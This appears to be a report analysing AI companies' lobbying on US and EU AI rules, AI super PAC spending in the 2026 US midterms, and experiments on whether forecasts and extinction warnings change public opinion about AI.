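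In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues studied written comments to federal agencies, which anyone may submit when an agency proposes a rule or asks for information. They began with 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests, and had 2,664 after removing short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns. They used AI models to find and classify the sources each comment cited. The table shows how many sources each group cited for every source a business cited, comparing comments of the same length.

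| Who commented | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | About 8 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

\* The difference from businesses could be due to chance.

These results count against one theory of regulatory capture, that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material nobody else can match. Businesses mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited more law, so companies may leave the legal arguments to them.

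Businesses were no more likely than other groups to cite their own work. Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but this contradicts their data. In university comments, 40% of the cited research papers were the university's own, compared with 16% for businesses. Across all groups, 38 organisations produced 55% of self-citations, and 13 of those organisations were civil society groups.

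Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because these groups cite many kinds of sources. That label goes too far, since the study did not record what any comment asked for, and an advocate can cite widely in support of a fixed position. The study also did not measure whether comments changed any rule. A separate study of 854 federal rules, which they cite, found that the binding text did not change about two thirds of the times an agency referred to a comment. A company that cites little in its written comments may also be more persuasive in a private meeting.

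### California and New York

Bills are a better test of influence because successive drafts show what changed. They also show how closely companies' requests matched their general statements. At the first of the Senate hearings, in May 2023, Altman asked for a federal agency to license the most capable models. Two years later, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

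SB 1047, a California bill, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It required developers to follow a written safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It let the state sue a developer whose model caused mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, which in California usually means helping to draft and promote it. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that tests AI models, and he gave up his stake after critics said he could profit from the bill.

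OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, arguing that Congress should handle the risks of AI and that the bill could drive engineers out of the state. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so following OpenAI's position would have meant no binding rules in the meantime. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, although it would have covered his company.

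In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to change Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill by dropping a planned state agency and preventing the state from punishing developers before any harm had occurred. In August, legislators removed the agency and sharply limited lawsuits before harm. Wiener's office said the amendments included several of Anthropic's proposals. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain.

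The amendments are strong evidence that a company changed an AI bill. They count as regulatory capture if they harmed the public, which people still dispute. Supporters of the original bill thought the state should be able to act before a disaster, while Anthropic thought officials did not yet know enough to prescribe precautions.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He said it could give the public a "false sense of security" by regulating large models regardless of their use, while small ones might be just as dangerous. Industry opponents had made similar arguments, but so had several Democratic members of Congress and some academics. The reasons Newsom gave publicly don't establish whether lobbying persuaded him.

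Newsom then asked three experts to help design a better approach. One was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047 and whose company, World Labs, had a16z among its investors. The group's June 2025 report nevertheless recommended more transparency, protection for whistleblowers and outside checks on companies' claims.

Wiener drew on that report for SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. It leaves out SB 1047's liability for disasters, and legislators removed a requirement for outside audits shortly before the final vote. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a poor example of big companies using regulation to shut out small ones.

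Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that it would formalise what leading companies already did. One of Wei's interviewees said companies support regulation because a law based on their existing practice requires them to change little and forces rivals to match them. Anthropic's endorsement fits that explanation, though it may also simply have thought the law was good. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's.

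New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained that the penalties could endanger smaller companies, although the bill covered only developers that had spent very large sums on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result.

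Companies wanted a weaker law and got one. But Hochul also had a reason any governor might have, which is that matching California's rules makes compliance simpler. New York also kept some stricter terms, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### The campaign to override state laws

Companies that disliked state laws could also ask the federal government to override them. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government be exempt from state AI rules. Two months later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years.

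OpenAI and Google pushed for the ban on state AI laws, arguing that differing state laws would create legal uncertainty and slow innovation, while Anthropic opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt and said the federal government should at least require transparency first. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

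| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Ten-year ban on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for federal or European compliance to count | Supported |
| Google | Opposed | No prominent campaign either way | Supported |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then gave qualified support | Endorsed | Opposed |

The side with more lobbying money lost the vote badly, but Anthropic cannot take much credit. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had objected to the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee withdrew from a compromise because she feared it would weaken protections for children and for musicians whose voices AI can copy. Her opposition helped to break up Republican support, and her reasons had nothing to do with human extinction.

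Later attempts in Congress also failed. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states. Birhane and colleagues describe the order as banning state AI regulation, but a president cannot cancel a state law by order. Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, accuses Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft of pushing for blanket pre-emption, and points to their gifts to Trump's political operation. The gifts and the order are public, but Trump's advisers already favoured light regulation, so the companies may have been rewarding that position.

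### The European Union's rules

OpenAI publicly called for AI regulation while privately asking European officials for less of it. Time reported in 2023 that the company had told them general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk under the planned AI Act. In May of that year, during a world tour to call for regulation, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

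The French developer Mistral had better access. Cédric O, who was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, became a Mistral shareholder and adviser. Two of Wei's interviewees independently mentioned his lobbying for an exemption that would help the company. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for general-purpose models. Mistral's lobbying may have influenced France, but a government that wants a national AI champion could take that position without being lobbied.

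The companies got only part of what they wanted. The final law requires all developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and to respect copyright. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations must also test them for safety and report incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules, unless they are among the most powerful.

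A code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues say that successive drafts weakened the code until its protections for human rights were optional. The code requires developers to assess four dangers, including loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it treats rights much less strictly. Industry pressure could explain this difference, but so could the drafters' priorities, because Bengio and other experts concerned about catastrophic risk led some of the drafting groups. Most leading American developers signed the code, but Meta refused, which suggests that the companies did not simply write it for themselves.

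### The White House in autumn 2026

On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). Fifteen days later, he and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *What's In A Name?*.

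Trump's AI task force set the first deadlines on 3 December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. California's legislators had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 a year earlier. The Accord brings audits back but sets no legal penalty for companies that ignore them.

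Eight days before the signing, Carney (2026) argued in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that big companies do not need to capture AI rules because they created them. People could suspect the same of an agreement that the regulated companies sign voluntarily, but the signatures show only that the companies could accept the terms. Some may have preferred no agreement at all.

Trump's tone kept shifting after the Accord. On 4 October he announced an AI task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). Yet on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

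Several explanations fit these dates. POGO describes growing criticism of AI from voters in both parties and from company insiders, and the midterm elections were approaching. The companies were also spending more on lobbying, though they wanted different things. Forecasts are a weaker explanation, since Vance had read *AI 2027* more than a year before. None of this shows what persuaded Trump. That would take evidence such as an adviser's account of the decision or drafts of the Accord with the requested changes marked.

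Trump may also have changed his mind less than the headlines suggest. Someone can dismiss the risk of human extinction as a hoax and still want companies to guard against cyberattacks or fraud. He has also accepted only guardrails that the companies agreed to.

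## What did AI money buy in the 2026 US elections?

AI money went to many candidates who won in 2026, but there is little sign that it decided any close race in November. Two networks of political committees did most of the spending, one seeking lighter rules on AI and the other stronger ones. Both drew on people who own or work for frontier AI companies. Some of the clearest effects were unintended. Advertisements against a New York assemblyman helped make him nationally known, and OpenAI's president stopped giving after his staff objected.

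### Two networks and several smaller committees

According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and federal pre-emption of state AI laws. Its largest donors are Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans. It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and later added Building the Future to campaign for data centres. A related nonprofit, Build American AI, has paid influencers to promote the network's message. Counts based on election filings generally exclude these payments unless the influencers tell people how to vote.

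In April 2026 the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that the network's super PACs had disclosed only $50 million in donations at about that time. The larger figure may have included donations that had been promised but not yet made, and at least one promise, worth $25 million, fell through.

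Two former members of Congress started Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, as Rozen reported for Reuters. It is a social-welfare nonprofit with three allied super PACs: Public First; Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans; and Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats. By the end of June 2026 it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its leader, Brad Carson, says its donors include employees of OpenAI and Google. Election filings show that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

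Anthropic restricted how its $40 million could be used in elections, but few people knew this at first. Anthropic (2026) mentioned no restriction when it announced the first half of the money in February, and newspapers assumed that it would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer later asked whether the gift complied with the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Anthropic replied that it had forbidden the group to use the money to influence federal elections. When it gave the second half in July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence the election of any federal, state or local candidate.

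The condition probably matters less than it seems to. Other donors can leave the educational work to Anthropic and put their own money into campaigns. Under the usual reading of tax law, a social-welfare nonprofit must keep political activity below half of its spending. So if Public First Action spends $40 million of Anthropic's money on education, it can spend nearly as much of other donors' money on candidates.

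Education can also look a lot like campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad saying "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to call him about AI safeguards. The ad may not count as political activity, since it doesn't tell anyone how to vote.

Smaller committees joined both sides. Guardrails Alliance, which calls itself a group of workers and activists, had spent $1.2 million against Leading the Future's candidates by mid-October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Tomorrow Together, a new committee that also favours regulation, announced $4 million in spending. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, funded You Can Push Back. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, backed Republican Senate candidates and warned in one advertisement that left-wing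 politicians would regulate AI "for their benefit". Meta funded its own super PACs in Texas and California.

The two main networks are rivals, but they agree on some points. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both want some safeguards, and that Carson would accept pre-emption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Fortune (2026) found that committees from both networks opposed progressives in the Illinois primaries who wanted relatively heavy regulation. An election between the networks' candidates is therefore not a simple vote for or against regulating AI.

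### The primary in New York's 12th District

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former employee of the data company Palantir, sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary for a safe congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future ran advertisements against him, including one that said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that the group said it supported regulating AI but wanted Congress to take the lead. The group supported the final RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened, and CNBC reported that it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

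Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Three other AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Public First spent about $15 million of that, and Larsen's committee spent $3.3 million. News reports gave different totals for the race because they counted different groups.

| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
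| $21.3 million | Sledge | The two main networks |
| More than $23 million | WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) | Groups linked to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| $27 million | Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* | $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, including money from Larsen's committee |
| More than $29 million | WYSU | All AI and technology groups |

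The two lowest totals cover mostly the same groups, so they may differ because they are based on different filings. Rogelberg's "proxy war" is a loose description because neither company paid for the advertisements directly. Brockman gave his own money to Leading the Future, and Anthropic's gift to Public First Action was not for campaigns.

Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won the primary on 23 June. With about 94% of ballot scanners reporting, he had 39.0% of the vote, Bores had 35.0%, and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of John F. Kennedy, had 10.8%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act too, but Leading the Future had not targeted him. In his victory speech, he told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. By October he had endorsed "aggressive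 federal regulation" of AI companies.

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Alex Bores, and he lost, but the seat went to Micah Lasher, who had much the same policy. The group's spending may not have caused the defeat, since Lasher was expected to win. Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg* records that the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, had endorsed Lasher in February. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg also contributed $10 million in support of Lasher. Bloomberg's money and Leading the Future's came to about $18 million, close to the $19 million spent for Bores, so the spending on the two sides may largely have cancelled out.

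Bores might even have done worse without the attacks, which brought him publicity and gave wealthy allies a reason to help. WYSU concluded that the advertisements and mailings mainly raised his profile in a crowded field. The election result alone can't separate these effects. To do that, researchers would need to poll the same voters repeatedly as the advertising began.

Both networks also wanted to influence politicians who were not on the ballot. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks technology money in politics, told WYSU before the vote that the winning side would use the result to threaten other candidates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg something similar. In his view, Leading the Future wanted to show that politicians who regulate AI without the industry's input become targets, while Public First wanted to show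 that such politicians will have support.

Early signs suggest that the threat was weak. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) quotes a remark that Leading the Future did not publicly celebrate Bores's loss. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race after resisting White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill and campaigning against AI super PACs. But these cases involve politicians who were willing to fight, and reporters cannot count the legislators who quietly decide not to write an AI bill.

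### The protest at OpenAI

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. The second payment never came, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI employees had criticised the gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. In June the company said publicly that no outside political group represented its views. Ten days later Brockman told staff in an internal message that he felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction for people here", and that he had no plans to give more.

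The next month, a group of OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which was campaigning against the candidates their president had helped to fund. Most people learned of Brockman's decision only when The New York Times reported it on 30 September.

*How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits the staff with the reversal, based on internal messages. Guardrails Alliance also said that pressure had worked, though it had an interest in saying so. Brockman's message is better evidence, because he mentioned the effect on staff when he announced the decision. Still, Leading the Future had expected the money in the first quarter, and the money was already late by June, so he may have had doubts before the protest grew.

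OpenAI's employees seem to have changed where the money went. The usual accusation in the AI debate is the reverse, that money changes what employees say. The employees had some leverage over OpenAI's leaders because frontier companies compete hard for researchers.

Other support for Leading the Future weakened too. An aide to the investor Ron Conway, one of its donors, said Conway regretted giving, and the main super PAC reported no new donations in the third quarter. Hashim and Irwin described it as in "dire straits". That is too strong for a group with more than $20 million in the bank, and Transformer, which published their article, is partly funded by AI safety donors. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He spoke before the general election, and he had reasons to say this regardless of the evidence, since his staff were angry and his company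 was trying to keep its distance from the super PAC.

### Where the rest of the money went

Totals for the whole election vary even more than those for the Bores race. Some cover only the primaries, and others include the cryptocurrency industry, which spent far more than AI did. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the combined figure for both industries. White's tracker also supplied the $79 million total for AI alone, which best answers how much AI super PACs spent on Congress.

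| Total | Who spent it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $44 million (CNBC) | The two main AI networks | 40 House and Senate candidates, up to the end of June |
| $50.7 million (Sledge) | The two main AI networks | Primaries |
| $79 million (Stan, from White's tracker) | AI super PACs | 68 House and Senate seats, over the whole election cycle |
| $112 million (White, in *Election results*) | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | The general election only |
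| $250 million (White) | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs | Primaries and the general election |

The network that opposed regulation had more money but spent less at first. By late June, its committees had spent $22 million, while those that favoured regulation had spent nearly $28 million, according to Transformer figures that Rogelberg cites. Much of the difference was money spent in support of Bores.

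By early July, 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were over had won, by CNBC's count, and Public First had won 10 of its 11 races, losing only the Bores race. These records are weak evidence that the money helped candidates win, because the two networks could choose to back candidates who were already likely to win. If each of Leading the Future's 26 candidates already had a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would have won without any help.

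Some of the candidates the AI networks backed were clearly favourites. Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans running in what Fox News called reliably Republican districts, and Trump had already endorsed two of them. But Sledge found that most of the AI networks' primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt. The Bores race accounts for a large part of that money.

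White's election-night figures, which cover primaries for 88 seats and combine AI and cryptocurrency money, show a higher success rate by seats than by dollars. The committees got the result they wanted in 80 seats (91%), but 28% of the money went to the losing side because they did worse in the expensive races.

Many of the advertisements barely mentioned AI, so even a successful campaign might not have changed anyone's view of it. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 promoting Chris Gober, a congressional candidate in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". The closest its advertising came to AI was his support for technology investment to "defeat China". According to The Intercept (2026), committees for the AI, cryptocurrency and gambling industries advertise on other subjects because voters tend to dislike all three. We therefore can't infer from a vote won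 this way whether the voter agrees with the sponsor.

### The November results

After the primaries, the AI networks mostly avoided close races. A few days before the election, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future had $31 million available in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million. Its largest spending on a competitive race was in South Carolina, where Annie Andrews, a Democrat, beat Darline Graham, whom she had nicknamed "Data Center Darline".

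The table gives the notable contests that White and Stan list. It omits spending in safe seats.

| Network or committee | What it backed or opposed | Spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Darline Graham (R), South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million, depending on the count | Graham lost |
| Leading the Future | Laurie Buckhout (R), North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 in the primary | Buckhout lost |
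| Public First | Opposed Gabe Evans (R), Colorado 8th District | $600,000 | Evans lost |
| Public First | Rhett Marques (R), Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 in the primary | Marques lost |
| Public First | Pete Ricketts (R), Nebraska Senate | $263,000 in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Buckhout, North Carolina 1st District | $612,000 | Buckhout lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas | About $2.1 million in total | All four lost |

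Public First called the night "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". It had a better record than Leading the Future in these few races, but its main success was opposing a Republican, and one of the two Republicans it had supported in primaries lost. According to Stan, most Republicans that either side backed in the closest races lost.

White's headline figures overstate how badly AI money did. Of the 12 competitive races with a result by the next morning, the side backed by AI or cryptocurrency money had lost nine, and $74.7 million had gone to losing campaigns. But more than $64 million of that was cryptocurrency money spent on one Senate race in Ohio. AI committees lost often in November, but they had spent relatively little on those races.

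### Why wins and losses cannot show the effect

Democrats won control of Congress by more than anyone had forecast. *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026) reports that the country voted a bit more than four points further towards them than public information had suggested. A Republican two points ahead in the polls would therefore, on average, have lost by about two. If AI advertisements had improved that candidate's margin by one point, the candidate would still have lost and the money would look useless, while the same gain for a Democrat might have looked decisive.

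The wave reached seats that had seemed secure. In March, candidates backed by Leading the Future won three Republican primaries in Texas and North Carolina, which "all but" guaranteed the group three new allies in Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). The North Carolina winner was apparently Buckhout, who lost in November. Montana's 1st District, another supposedly safe Republican seat, was still too close to call the morning after the election.

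Much larger sums failed in the same wave. Elon Musk spent an estimated $474 million trying to keep Congress Republican, according to The Fulcrum's opinion article *Elon Musk spent $474M trying to save Congress for Republicans* (2026). The article concludes that money can't buy elections, but the result doesn't establish that, because Republicans might have lost more seats without Musk, just as Graham might have lost by more without Leading the Future.

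Voters also went against the industry in nearly all the local ballot measures on data centres held the same day, which makes the election results even harder to interpret. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats win important races. Andrews's nickname for Graham shows that at least one campaign thought the issue would help it. But voters had many other reasons to choose Democrats, and AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in one large survey that Rogelberg cites. How people voted on a nearby data centre also reveals little about how they chose a senator.

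AI's unpopularity may have influenced where the money went as well as what it achieved. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks avoided close races because they had realised how far the public had turned against AI. If so, the networks stayed out of the races where their advertisements could have backfired, and results from the races they entered can't show whether the advertisements would have backfired in the others.

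A better test would compare candidates who received AI money with similar candidates who didn't, in districts with similar polls and the same national swing. With so few contested races, even that test might detect only a large effect. The November results therefore rule out AI committees being able to reliably decide close races, but they don't rule out a small effect in either direction. This applies to both Public First and Leading the Future. Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans in Colorado, had the support of safety-minded donors, but he was also a Democrat in a year that favored his party.

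### The cryptocurrency model

The AI networks copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which was the largest corporate donor of the 2024 election, according to GZERO Media. Fairshake built a huge reserve of money, attacked a few opponents and gave to likely allies in both parties. White calls part of the method "back the winners". Small donations to near-certain winners earn goodwill and improve a committee's success rate. In 2024, Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group linked to the exchange Coinbase, endorsed a group of candidates of whom 82% already had at least a 75% chance of winning.

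Fairshake's best-known victory in 2024 was the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who had criticised the cryptocurrency industry. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said afterwards that being against cryptocurrency was "a good way to end your career". Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat in 2026 and won, although the industry spent more on that contest than it had on any previous race. The most obvious change was the national mood, which favoured Republicans in 2024 and Democrats in 2026. Brown's 2024 defeat was therefore weaker evidence of Fairshake's power than many politicians thought.

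That mistake may have helped the industry. CNBC notes that after the 2024 election Congress passed a major law on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to ordinary ones, and made progress on a wider bill that large cryptocurrency companies wanted. Lawmakers who feared Fairshake may have been more willing to cooperate, whether or not it could really end their careers. Trump had also promised to help the industry, so the money doesn't fully explain these gains.

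AI money is less likely to frighten politicians the way cryptocurrency money did. Cryptocurrency companies mostly wanted similar laws, whereas a politician attacked by Leading the Future can now expect help from Public First or Guardrails Alliance. Voters also have more direct experience of AI than of cryptocurrency, through their jobs, children and electricity bills.

It is harder to rule out that the money bought goodwill. In October, Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future had spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The spending makes little sense as an attempt to elect opponents of regulation, but it could help the network get a hearing from someone likely to write AI law. If that was the aim, the evidence will come from bills and votes in the new Congress, which meets in January 2027.

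## Do forecasts and warnings change what the public thinks?

Warnings about AI can make people more worried, but the effects in experiments are small and often don't change which policies people support. Telling people that AI will arrive sooner makes little difference. American opinion turned sharply against AI in 2023, when extinction warnings first became widespread, but too much else happened that year to attribute the shift to the warnings alone. National concern has changed much less since then, although young people have become more worried and the political parties' views have diverged.

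### Does an earlier date alarm people?

Forecasters who expect advanced AI soon often hope that a close date will spur people to act. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, tested this on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three randomly chosen groups read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth read no forecast. People given the earlier dates were generally no more concerned about job losses than people given the later ones, and no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or public money for retraining.

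Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast that AI would take jobs were more concerned about unemployment than the fourth group, which read none. The date in the forecast had no effect, and the extra concern did not change which policies people wanted.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, enough to detect a large difference between the dates but not one of two or three percentage points. Some participants may also have doubted the forecast, in which case its date would hardly matter to them. The experiment was about jobs, and a date for human extinction might have a different effect.

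### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Advocates of the present-harms view argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The 10,800 participants were all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read five headlines with short introductions, about extinction, immediate harms or AI's benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

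The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm did not fall, and in the first experiment they rose by 0.18 points. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

One result suggested distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance. Its margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely, so if extinction headlines distract individual readers at all, the effect is probably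 very small.

However, critics of extinction talk are often more concerned about institutions than about individual readers. Even if people can worry about two dangers at once, legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human-like, points out that the experiments leave open whether extinction narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The EU's code of practice could be an example, since it treats catastrophic dangers more strictly than dangers to human rights. But we can't tell from the code alone whether concern about one displaced concern about the other.

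### Political speeches and petitions

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) examines why AI had not divided voters as earlier economic upheavals had. The researchers surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some participants read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, attributed to a fictitious politician, and the rest read no statement. The Italian province of Bolzano funded the work, and the Rockwool Foundation pays one author's salary.

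Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised support for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. About two months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences. This smaller survey would probably have detected an effect of the original 6.7 points, but it could easily have missed an effect half that size.

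Optimistic statements mostly reassured people who had started out pessimistic, while pessimistic statements mostly worried people who had started out optimistic. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had avoided the subject, since a party gains little from an issue that brings voters' views closer together.

Participants could also say whether they would sign a Change.org petition about AI. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about three points, while the pessimistic one had no clear effect. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore misleading about warnings. About 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did, which is a reason to be cautious about any message test that only asks people what they would do. The researchers couldn't match the actual signatures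 to the statements people had read.

### Tests run by campaigners

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a message test run by the Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for AI regulation. Two of the four authors work for the foundation, and the others work for the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

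This method ranks messages but can't show whether any of them works. The six themes would be ranked from first to last whether all of them were persuasive or none were. With three messages per theme, a single badly written one can lower the theme's average. This happened to mental health, because few people liked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real.

The low ranking of extinction is still believable. It fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people think immediate harms are more likely. It also goes against the experience of the authors who reported it, who write that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children partly because this could lead to rules that also prevent catastrophe, so a campaign's message may reveal little about what its organisers fear most.

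Extinction arguments may be more persuasive when people hear them at length. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Harvard's science division and library organised the event with the Harvard Book Store. It lasted about an hour and included objections from Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher. Before and after it, people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

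Among the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven broad ranges and the median moved up only one range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 stayed in the same range. Newcomers' estimates changed most. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it.

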